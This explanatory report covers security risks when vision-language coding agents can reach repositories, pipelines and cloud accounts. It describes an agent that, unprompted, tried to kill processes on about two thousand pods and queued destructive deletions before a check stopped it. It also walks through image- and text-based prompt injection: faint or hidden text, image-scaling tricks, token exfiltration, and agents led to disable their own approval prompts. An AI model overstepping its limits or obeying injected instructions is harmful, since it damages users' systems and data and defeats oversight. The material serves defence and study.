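# Vision-Language Models with Access to Repositories, Deployment Pipelines and Infrastructure: Security Risks

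## What these models do in software engineering and what they can access

A vision-language model is an artificial intelligence system that takes images and text as input and produces text, including computer code. Developers use these models to read a project's files, find the cause of a bug, write the fix and check the result. A model becomes a coding agent when it runs in a loop with tools that let it open files, edit code and execute commands. Some coding agents run on a developer's laptop. Others run on servers, where they review other people's code or help release it, and the files they write can create or change machines, networks and permissions in a cloud account. Coding agents create a security problem because they both read material from many people, including strangers, and can act on what they read.

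### How a picture becomes model input

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text that software represents as numbers. *Seeing Is Coding* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages for processing a picture alongside text. First, the system receives the picture as a grid of coloured pixels, together with a typed request. Second, software cuts the grid into square patches, for example 14 by 14 pixels, and a neural network called a visual encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers that captures its appearance. Third, an adapter merges neighbouring patches and converts them into the numerical format that the language model uses for text. Fourth, the model joins the visual tokens (T_v) and text tokens (T_text) into one sequence, [T_v ; T_text], and processes all of it with the same layers.

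According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for the company's Claude models, one visual token covers a block of 28 by 28 pixels. An image therefore uses ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ tokens, with each quotient rounded up. A full-screen capture of 1920 by 1080 pixels uses 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. OpenAI uses a similar method. Its *Image cost calculator* divides a 1024 by 1024 image into 32 × 32 patches, and OpenAI bills 1,229 tokens for it after applying a multiplier of 1.2. Large images may be scaled down before the model processes them, so the model does not always process exactly the image that a person sees. Claude models older than version 4.7, for example, receive the same full-screen capture at 1456 by 819 pixels.

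The model receives images and text in one sequence, so a sentence in a screenshot ends up alongside the sentence the user typed. At least some current models can also read text in images well, even when it is shrunk. Shi and colleagues rendered source code as images and asked seven models questions about it. Gemini-3-Pro answered 79.5% correctly when the image used an eighth as many tokens as the text would have, compared with 74.8% when it was given the text. That gap is small for a test of 200 questions, and most of the other models lost a good deal of detail between fourfold and eightfold compression.

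### The agent loop

A model by itself only returns text. The harness, the software around the model, chooses what the model reads, which tools it has and which actions need a person's approval. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request.
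2. The model processes the prompt and returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The model processes the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until it returns an answer with no tool call in it.

Codex plans inside the same loop, using a tool that only updates a list of steps. Each item in the starting prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The harness therefore labels its sources, but the labels are in the same input as everything else and work only if the model respects them.

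The prompt grows with every step. A file that the agent opens stays in its input until the harness condenses the history into a summary, and a screenshot returned by a tool can stay just as long. The limits on the agent's actions vary by tool. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but the sandbox does not cover tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Those tools have to enforce their own limits.

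### One bug report, from screenshot to cloud account

A hypothetical example shows how much such an agent accesses during an ordinary task. A customer of an online shop notices that the product photos have turned into grey boxes. The shop keeps its code on GitHub in a public repository, which stores the project's files and their change history. The customer opens an issue there with a two-line description of the problem and a screenshot.

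A developer at the shop assigns the issue to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's own coding agent. For visual tasks, GitHub recommends putting the image in the issue, describing the job and assigning the issue to the agent, which analyses the image and description together. GitHub removes images larger than 3 MiB from the request, so the agent never sees them. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* also describes automations that start the agent without a developer assigning the issue, either on a schedule or when an event occurs, such as someone opening an issue. If a new issue starts the agent, it may well read the report before any employee does.

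Prompt injection is content that an agent treats as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no authority over the agent. The customer has no such authority, so a sentence addressed to the agent in the text of the customer's report or in the screenshot would be prompt injection if the agent treated it as an instruction.

**Repository analysis.** The agent starts work in a temporary environment with a copy of the code. The harness loads the project's instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where the team has written how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. The agent treats this file as instructions to obey, rather than as material to examine like most files in the repository, so anyone who can change it can direct the agent. The agent then searches for the code that displays photos, opens a few files and finds the cause. The team has moved the photos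 to a new storage area in its cloud account, and the web server has no permission to read that area.

If the developer had run an agent on a laptop instead, it could have had access to more. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what the company's coding agent can access when started in a folder: the files there, the state of the repository, the instruction file, any connected services, and the terminal, where it can run any command the user could. If the developer has already logged in to the cloud account from that terminal, the agent's commands can use that login. Permission settings determine which commands need the developer's consent first.

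The repair takes two edits. One corrects the address of the photos in the page template. The other adds a permission to an infrastructure-as-code file, which declares the servers, networks and permissions that should exist so that a tool such as Terraform can create or change them to match. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* describes how the agent creates its own branch, a parallel copy of the code, and opens a draft pull request, which is a proposal to merge that branch into the main version. The agent pushes its edits to the branch as it works and asks for a review at the end. By default, GitHub restricts the agent to a single repository, one branch and one pull request per task. It ends every session within 59 minutes, and a firewall limits internet access, partly to reduce the risk that malicious instructions lead the agent to leak code.

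The new pull request triggers the shop's CI/CD pipeline, the automation that builds, tests, reviews and releases software when the repository changes. On GitHub, workflow files in the repository define the pipeline, and each job runs on a machine called a runner. One job runs the tests, and another may start a second coding agent to review what the first one wrote. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study that used text to attack live review agents of this kind, reports that such an agent has an access token for the repository, can execute commands on the runner and can post comments that everyone can read. In some configurations it can also trigger further workflows.

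Pipelines need secrets, such as access tokens, API keys and database passwords, because a job must log in to a server to release software there. An access token is a string of characters that works like a password, and is unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes.

A developer at the shop reads the pull request, sees two sensible edits and merges them. The merge starts a release job. The job's runner takes a cloud credential from the project's secrets, publishes the new page and runs Terraform to grant the web server its permission, after which the photos reappear.

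The first agent never held the cloud credential. It wrote a line in a file, and after a brief human review the pipeline turned that line into a change to the live cloud account. A list of an agent's own permissions therefore understates what the agent can affect. The change to the live account is also the hardest step to undo. Claude Code saves copies of files before it edits them so that the user can undo the edits, but Anthropic notes that this does not work for databases, outside services or deployments.

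### Where images come in

Pictures can reach a coding agent in several ways besides the screenshot in the bug report. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 150 systems that turn pictures into software. Their inputs include screenshots, hand-drawn sketches, finished interface designs, flowcharts, other software diagrams and pictures of visual bugs. Pictures are useful to developers because describing an intricate layout in words is inefficient and loses information, as *Beyond NL2Code* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out.

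For security it matters who controls the pixels, and that varies a lot:

| Image | What the agent does with it | Who determines its content |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of a bug | Finds and repairs the fault, or writes a test for it | Whoever files the report, possibly a stranger |
| Interface design or sketch | Writes the web page or app screen | A designer or client |
| Architecture diagram or flowchart | Writes code with the structure shown | Anyone who can edit the project's documents |
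| Rendered page | Compares it with the design and corrects the code | The agent's own code, plus any data the page loads |
| Drawing of the repository's structure | Locates the files to change | A drawing tool, using the names of files and functions in the project |

In July 2026, GitHub turned on image and PDF input for every Copilot plan, in the code editor, on the website and in the terminal (*Copilot vision is generally available*, 2026). Before then, business and enterprise customers had to enable a policy for preview features to use image input.

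Agents work with rendered pages most often when building interfaces, because looking at the page is the natural way to check the work. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents five visual tools modelled on familiar programming commands. The tools describe a whole image, locate an element in it, examine a detail, check whether a region matches a description, and list the differences between two images. A separate vision-language model inspects the images and sends the results to the agent. When agents had to reproduce 100 complex web pages, 100 graphics and 100 three-dimensional objects from pictures, the tools improved every measure for all four image-capable models. For Claude Opus 4.8, the score for matching the outlines on a web page (1 is perfect) rose from 0.33 to 0.43.

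With the tools, GLM-5.2, which cannot take images, scored 0.59 on half of the web pages, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.54 on the full set using its own vision. This matters for security because using a text-only model doesn't guarantee that the content of pictures stays out of an agent's input. The tool returns a description of the picture, which can include any words in it.

Drawings of repository structure are more experimental. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories*, built a tool that draws a project as a graph, with files, classes and functions as points and relations such as "imports" or "calls" as lines. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. When agents received only graph images instead of the usual text output, the share of bugs solved fell from 55.0% to 41.4% for GPT-5-mini, from 70.3% to 55.0% for Kimi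 K2.5 and from 51.0% to 16.9% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. All three also cost more to run, because they kept requesting more graphs to make up for the missing text.

Adding the graphs to the normal text worked better. Ma and colleagues report savings of up to 26% in input tokens with accuracy maintained or improved, but their detailed results are a little more mixed. GPT-5-mini used 25% fewer input tokens (the 26% is its reduction in cost) and solved 55.4% of the 500 bugs. This was a gain of 0.4 points, or two bugs, which is safer to read as no loss. GPT-5.1 used 22% fewer input tokens, but its solve rate fell by 2.2 points. Kimi K2.5 used 5% more input tokens, and its solve rate rose by 1.8 points.

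The vision-only approach probably failed because the graphs showed only how the parts of the code connect, so the models could not see the lines they had to repair. Shi and colleagues put the code itself in the picture, which probably explains why models could read it about as well as text. For now, pictures supplement text in repository work. These experiments show what agents can take from images, but none tested an attack, so how easily an image can mislead an agent remains an open question.

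### How widely developers use them

Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's public code in September 2026 for workflow files that refer to the three main vendors' ready-made agents. They found roughly 30,300 for Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI Action. These are the most relevant figures for pipelines because each file sets up an agent to work on a runner. However, they count files, not projects, and exclude private repositories, where most companies keep their code.

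Coding agents are used far more widely outside pipelines. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as a credit line on a change. They estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of the projects had adopted an agent by 21 February 2026. An earlier version of the study had put the range at 15.85% to 22.60%. The share is higher among new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes agents as already ubiquitous in its sample, with a large proportion of projects built almost entirely by them. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market*, a less rigorous source, found signs of an agent in 21% of the 1,805 most recent public pull requests it sampled.

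*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) analyzed 25,264 agent-written pull requests from 2,361 repositories and found that a relatively small group of projects accounted for most of the intensive use, and that larger projects involved only a small fraction of their contributors. None of these counts separates agents that receive images from agents that receive only text. In most cases, though, the underlying model can accept images. Anthropic offers image input on every current Claude model, so the models behind the most common of the three pipeline agents can all read an image if the harness passes it to them.

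## Why access raises the stakes of an injected instruction

Suppose the screenshot in the online shop's bug report contains an instruction addressed to the model. An employee who pastes the picture into a chatbot without tools might get a wrong answer. A coding agent that obeys the same instruction can do more harm, and how much depends on its permissions. If it can read a credential and reach the internet, it can send the credential to the attacker. If it can publish software, it can put hostile code into the next release. If it has an administrator's login to the cloud account, it can delete the database.

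Text alone has already led to a leaked access token and an unauthorised software release. Security researcher Johann Rehberger's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* (Embrace The Red) shows how text on a web page made the coding agent OpenHands send its GitHub access token to an outside server. The model refused at first but complied when the request was reworded. An anonymous attacker also obtained the publishing secrets of Cline, another coding agent, and released an unauthorised version of it. Willison notes that this version only installed a further agent, OpenClaw, and that the attacker could have done much worse.

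### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about this problem long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company gave its compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

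A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using authority they don't have themselves. Hardy's compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but it couldn't specify which one to use when it opened a file. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would have written its debugging output using a capability supplied by the user, who had none for the billing file.

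When a coding agent obeys an outsider's instruction, the attacker initiates an action with the user's authority, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes it. An ordinary access check doesn't catch this, because the agent does have permission to read the file or push the change.

The problem is harder to fix in an agent, though. The compiler's two tasks were separate pieces of code, so a programmer could attach a different permission to each. An agent receives its user's request and the stranger's screenshot in one sequence of tokens, and has to infer what its user wanted. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes the agent as confused about what its user intended, whereas the classical deputy was confused about whom it was serving.

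For this reason David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers can stop SQL injection, a familiar attack on databases, by sending commands and data separately, but a language model offers no equivalent separation. David C therefore advises developers to estimate the damage as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. One rule that follows is that a model processing someone's content should have no more privileges than that person. In the shop example, an agent reading a customer's screenshot could do only what the customer can do, such as comment on the issue, so it would be safe but unable to repair the photos.

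### The lethal trifecta and its limits

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a simpler test. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- **Private data.** The agent can read something the attacker wants, such as unpublished code or a key on a developer's laptop.
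- **Untrusted content.** An attacker's text or images can reach the model. Willison names images explicitly, though most of the attacks he lists used text.
- **Outward communication.** The agent can send information somewhere the attacker can see it.

The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. Willison usually recommends removing outward communication, since an agent without private data or outside content is much less useful. But outward communication is hard to remove completely, because any web request can carry data in its address. The OpenHands token leaked through a request to load an image. Public comments and pull requests can also carry data out. Willison gives the example of GitHub's own MCP server, a single tool that combined all three because it could read issues from strangers, access private repositories and publish pull requests.

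Sabotage, such as deleting a database, needs no outward communication. The Tymshare user destroyed the billing records without receiving any data. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) sorts attackers' goals into five classes: stealing data, inserting hostile code, gaining higher privileges, disrupting work and keeping long-term access. Of these, the trifecta describes only data theft well. Cutting the agent's network access does little against inserted code, because the code will run later on a pipeline's runner or a customer's computer, with whatever network access that machine has.

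In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) concedes that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes a broader rule from Meta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in a session: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state includes deletion, publishing and every other write.

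Willison then objected that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters to the user, so an agent without such access could only change things in a sandbox or similar. Meta also changed its label for two-property combinations from "safe" to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, an agent that reads bug reports from strangers and edits the shop's live code has all three properties, even though the repository is public. Meta's example of a coding agent avoids the problem by filtering out material from untrusted authors, but the shop can't do that if it wants an agent to handle customers' bug reports.

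### A simple model of the expected loss

The trifecta and the Rule of Two identify dangerous combinations, but they don't estimate how much an attack would cost. A simple model can. Call it an exposure each time the agent processes content that carries an injected instruction, and let *p* be the probability that the instruction succeeds in one exposure. If *n* exposures are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

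**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each of *n* = 200 injection attempts independently has a *p* = 1% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The expected number of successes is *np* = 2. If each success causes a loss *L*, the expected total loss is *npL*, and *L* depends on what the agent's permissions let the attacker do.

A value of 1% is plausible for illustration. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% per attempt across 13 models. Most scenarios placed the instructions in text, and the rest placed them on screens the agent viewed as screenshots. The attackers had unusual advantages, such as seeing the conversation and knowing exactly which tool call to aim for, so a stranger would probably succeed less often. Two hundred exposures is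 a lot for a small team but not for a popular public project, where anyone can open an issue for free.

In the table below, p stays at 1% and n at 200, and only the agent's access changes. All dollar amounts are invented for illustration.

| Access | Example of a successful attack | L | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | An employee follows bad advice | $100 | $200 |
| Read a private repository and post replies | Source code or a key leaks | $20,000 | $40,000 |
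| Write code and publish releases | Customers install a poisoned version | $1 million | $2 million |
| Administer a cloud account | The database and its backups disappear | $10 million | $20 million |

The chance of at least one success is 87% in every row. To bring the cloud administrator's expected loss down to that of the agent that reads and replies, the company would have to either cut p by a factor of 500, to one success in 50,000 exposures, or take away the administrator's login, which would work immediately.

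The first row applies only to a model with no tools, and many chatbots now have some. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul got Claude's ordinary chat to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through its web-reading tool, a vulnerability Anthropic has since fixed. In the second row, L is much smaller if outsiders can't see the agent's replies and the agent has no other way to send data out.

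For the larger losses, npL is probably too high. The shop can lose the same database only once before someone steps in, so a better estimate for the last row is L times the chance of at least one success, or about $8.7 million.

### Where independence fails

Real exposures are rarely independent. Suppose an attacker posts the same text 200 times, and the text either always works on the model or never does. If there is a 1% chance that it works, the chance of at least one success is 1%, compared with 87% for independent attempts, but if one attempt succeeds, all 200 do. The expected number of successes is two in both cases. As long as every success causes the same loss, correlation therefore leaves the expected loss, npL, unchanged but replaces frequent small incidents with rare, very large ones.

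There is evidence of this kind of correlation. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and several model families, so one good attack could affect many companies at once. Repeated attempts on a single model also show correlation. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in about 86% of cases after ten attempts. The measured figure was 78.6% after 200, which suggests that some of the attacks had almost no chance of working however often the attacker repeated them.

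An attacker who learns from failures raises p from one attempt to the next. A defender who notices a failed tool call can investigate and end the series early, which lowers n. The 87% is best read as an illustration of how small probabilities add up, not as a forecast.

### What makes a single success expensive

A useful concept for L is the "maximum completed effect" from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), meaning the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. It is narrower than the blast radius, which is everything an attacker with full control of the agent could read, change or destroy. An agent that can only propose a release has a smaller maximum completed effect than one that can publish it, provided the person who approves the release examines it properly.

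Standing credentials raise L because they stay valid after the task is finished, so a thief can keep using them. OpenAI advises companies to issue short-lived credentials restricted to one task. For keys that a coding agent can see, Willison suggests using non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief can do less with a stolen key.

Irreversible actions also raise L. A developer can discard a bad edit on a branch but cannot take back a leaked customer list. Anthropic uses a similar distinction to grade harm from its coding agent on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

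An agent works fast, which leaves people little time to intervene. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude, with no attacker involved, tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped it. An injected instruction could make an agent with the same access run the same commands.

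The loss from a compromised software release grows with the number of people who install it. The Cline attacker needed one set of publishing secrets to reach everyone who downloaded the unauthorised version. Those users had no say in the agent's permissions, but users bear much of the loss from such an attack. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate L.

Finally, L can grow during an attack. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises two weeks of Rehberger's reports on coding agents and other AI tools. In several of the attacks, injected text led the agent to edit its own settings and give itself more dangerous tools. For example, GitHub Copilot could be made to switch off its own approval prompts and then run any command without asking. An estimate of L based on the agent's initial settings would have missed this increase. Maloyan and Namiot report that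 Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### Could better models make p negligible?

Attack success rates have fallen a great deal. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Some returned text to the agent, and others showed it a browser through screenshots. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action. Without the extra safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

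Even with no successes in 720 attempts, p could be above zero. If all the attempts were independent, a true rate of up to about 0.4% would be consistent with the result at 95% confidence, and at 0.4% the chance of at least one success in 200 exposures is 55%. Ten runs of one scenario probably resemble each other, and counting each scenario only once raises the upper limit to about 4%. The testers had also optimised their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so an attacker who targets the current model directly may do better. The choice of product also matters, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a 5.83% success rate in the same test with Codex's automatic review turned on.

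Within weeks of the announcement, Rehberger got past auto mode. Willison (2026) explains in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Claude Code unpacked a downloaded archive and then ran code that loaded a hostile file from the archive. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack worked in three of five runs, one variant in three of five, and another in four of five. These samples are too small for a reliable rate. Willison also accepted a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed a malicious instruction. The attack doesn't contradict the zero result, but it shows that p for injected instructions isn't the only probability that matters.

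There is also a theoretical argument that p cannot be reduced to zero. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden action looks legitimate, and that rules tight enough to stop this will also block legitimate work. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from published tests, which show partial risk reduction and no general solution. Neither paper rules out reducing p enough for most purposes.

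How low p needs to be depends on L. At 0.09%, the cloud administrator in the table still has an expected loss of $1.8 million, 45 times that of the agent that reads and replies at 1%. Companies may also respond to safer models by letting agents run longer and with fewer restrictions, which would raise n and L as p falls. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

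### Could a malicious dependency already do the same damage?

Software projects already run packages of code written by strangers, called dependencies. A malicious dependency can steal keys or delete files as soon as a developer installs or runs it. This attack needs no language model, so it is fair to ask what prompt injection adds.

Giving an agent a developer's permissions adds little to the maximum damage, because hostile code running with those permissions can already do nearly everything a hijacked agent can. It does change who can attempt an attack. The author of a malicious dependency has to write working code and get it into the project, whereas someone attacking an agent may need only to file a bug report. *Silent Egress* points out that the attacker can describe the goal in ordinary language, without knowing which tools the agent has or how they work. In the model's terms, L is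 about the same but n is likely to be larger.

The two attacks can also be combined. OpenAI describes repository content that tells an agent to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test. In response to Anthropic's zero result, Willison raised a harder case, in which a package's instructions for running its tests include fetching a second, malicious package. Each step looks like normal setup work, and Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would catch the attack. A sandbox with no production credentials would limit the damage in both examples, whether or not the model recognised the attack.

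## How an image carries an instruction into the model

The customer who filed the online shop's bug report controls every pixel of the screenshot. An attacker in that position could write an instruction that anyone can read, or make it too small or faint for a person to notice. The attacker could also arrange the pixels so that words appear only when software shrinks the picture, or alter them to steer the model without words. The less visible techniques generally require more knowledge of the target, and most fail more easily when the image changes.

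### Why a model obeys words in a picture

Training teaches a model to read text in images and to follow instructions, and the shared sequence of tokens does not prevent it from following instructions it reads in an image. People noticed this as soon as GPT-4 could take images, and Willison (2023) collected several early examples in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*. In one, Rehberger uploaded a cartoon robot whose speech bubbles made the model send a summary of a private conversation to his server. Willison argued that language models are gullible and have to stay that way because they are useful only if they follow instructions.

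A model that can read an instruction in an image won't necessarily follow it. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, wrote commands on a photo of a tiger and showed it to models of different sizes. All of them could report the text when asked, but only the largest, such as GPT-4 and a 72-billion-parameter version of the open model Llava, did what it said. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) found the same split: Llava models with 7 to 34 billion parameters never gave the answer that the image dictated, while the 72-billion version gave it in 69% of tests when the text was large. These models are old now, but the pattern suggests that models that are better at following instructions in general are also more likely to obey text in images, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

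Some models are less likely to follow instructions in an image than the same instructions in typed text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) tested four models on 1,000 harmful requests, both as typed text and as images of the same text. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the typed requests and at most 8% of the pictured ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 47% and 22%. The gap was much smaller for Mistral-Large-3 (85% and 76%) and the small Qwen3-VL-4B (49% and 48%). This is only indirect evidence about prompt injection, because the user in these tests told the model to follow the image. *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes turning text into images as a defence.

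Filters that inspect text strings miss instructions carried in images. A picture reaches the system as encoded colour values, so a search for a suspicious phrase finds nothing even if the phrase fills the image. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a platform filter that strips HTML comments, which can hide text, before an issue reaches an agent. Such a filter does not remove words in an attached screenshot. A defender can extract the words from the picture and check them, but the extraction software may receive the full-size image while the model receives a smaller one, and some attacks contain no words to extract.

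### Text that anyone can read

The simplest technique is to write the instruction in the image as legible text. The attacker needs to know almost nothing about the target, and large letters stay readable after moderate resizing. However, a person can read the text too, so the attack works only if nobody looks at the image.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 306 web pages that imitated Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and Messenger. A user gave the agent a harmless task and left it unsupervised. A pop-up, email or chat message on the page contained an instruction to do something else, such as find a file with bank details and use it to fill in a form. The two computer-use agents tested could control a whole machine, which they viewed through screenshots. The agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed the attacker's task at rates that ranged from 17%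 on the BBC page to 46% on Messenger. With Sonnet 3.5, the range was 0% to 51%.

The same study reports success rates of up to 100% for browser-use agents, but those figures are weak evidence about images because the injected text was also in each page's HTML, which these agents could read directly. DeepSeek-V3, which can't take images, completed the attacker's task in 79% of the Amazon cases. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

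Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task 97% of the time when the user asked it to reply to emails, but only 17% of the time when the user asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues conclude that an agent is more likely to follow an instruction that resembles its assigned work. This probably still matters for coding agents, because fixing a bug often involves editing files and running commands, and an injected instruction to do either would resemble that work.

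*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful measurements on 2026 models. It tested models on 100 questions about scanned documents, with one line of text added to the top of each scan. The models also had a tool, with a note to use it only if the user's request explicitly required it. An attack counted as a success only if the model called the tool with exactly the arguments the attacker had chosen, in a format that software would execute.

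Ordinary written instructions succeeded in 0% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues then rewrote the line, replacing the description of a new task with the output the attacker wanted and an instruction to start the answer with it. The model could still answer the user's question afterwards, so the two requests didn't compete. With no further tuning, this change raised success to 4% on Claude and 32% on Gemini, but lowered it to 6% on GPT-5.5.

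Success rates rose much more when another model repeatedly rewrote the line, using the target's responses as feedback, for up to 1,600 queries per image. They reached 47% on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker instead tried to make the target reveal personal details from its confidential instructions, the rates were 90% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 99% on the other two.

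These numbers are for an attacker who can practise on the same model with the same picture and question, which a stranger who files one bug report usually can't do. Lines tuned on one document still worked with a different document and question 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. Lines tuned on Claude worked 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. An attacker can therefore do much of the practice on other documents or another model, but the attack will be less reliable.

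All three models are slightly older than the current ones. The 720 failed attempts against Anthropic's newer models suggest that success rates may be lower today, but only some of those attempts used screenshots, so they don't show how well the newer models resist a carefully tuned image.

### Small and faint text

An attacker who expects a person to glance at the image can shrink the text or make its colour close to the background. Riley Goodside did this to GPT-4 in 2023 with off-white letters on a white square that looked blank. The security team at Brave, a browser company, later used text that people couldn't see to attack Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes a user asking Comet about a screenshot that contained hidden instructions to look up the user's email address and send it to an outside website.

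Whether this works depends heavily on the model. Chen and colleagues varied the appearance of their injected line and measured how often it still produced the attacker's tool call:

| Version of the image | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, high-contrast line at the top | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Same line in the centre | 0% | 18% | 63% |
| Letters 8 pixels high | 5% | 7% | 76% |
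| Line almost matches the page colour | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Saved as a low-quality JPEG | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Shrunk to half size and enlarged again | 4% | 25% | 57% |

Gemini obeyed faint text, which a person would probably overlook, nearly as often as text in plain view. Hiding the line from people mostly stopped the other two models from acting on it, and may have kept them from reading it at all. An attacker who wants to use faint text therefore has to know, or guess, which model will read it. The rates in the last two rows could be higher if attackers tuned their lines to survive compression or resizing, which these attackers had not done.

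Balakrishnan and colleagues found a similar threshold for size. On images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, instructions in letters 6 pixels high almost never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the success rate levelled off at around 10 to 12 pixels. This may be partly because very small letters fill only a fraction of the block of pixels that each visual token represents. Heavy blur cut the success rate on Claude from 18% to 0.7%.

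Hiding the text by matching it to the colours of a photograph is also unreliable. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), the highest success rate with this method was 25%. Chen and colleagues note that no user had given the model in that study a competing task.

Attackers can automate the search for text that is still readable to the model, as *AgentTypo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does for text inside web page images. According to Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, the method repeatedly adjusts the text's position, size, colour and contrast, and needs no access to the model's internals. The models Promptfoo lists, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are all several generations old.

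### Text that appears only when software shrinks the image

When software scales down a large image for the model, it calculates each pixel of the small image from a group of pixels in the large one. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, uses a block of 4 by 4 pixels and gives some more weight than others. An attacker can brighten just the heavily weighted pixels. At full size they look like slight noise in a dark area, but they determine the colour of the corresponding pixels in the small image.

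In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published a working attack based on this effect in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. The company's tool, Anamorpher, starts from a picture with large dark areas and calculates which pixels to change. After scaling, the background of those areas turns red while the hidden text stays black, so the model receives readable text that wasn't visible in the original.

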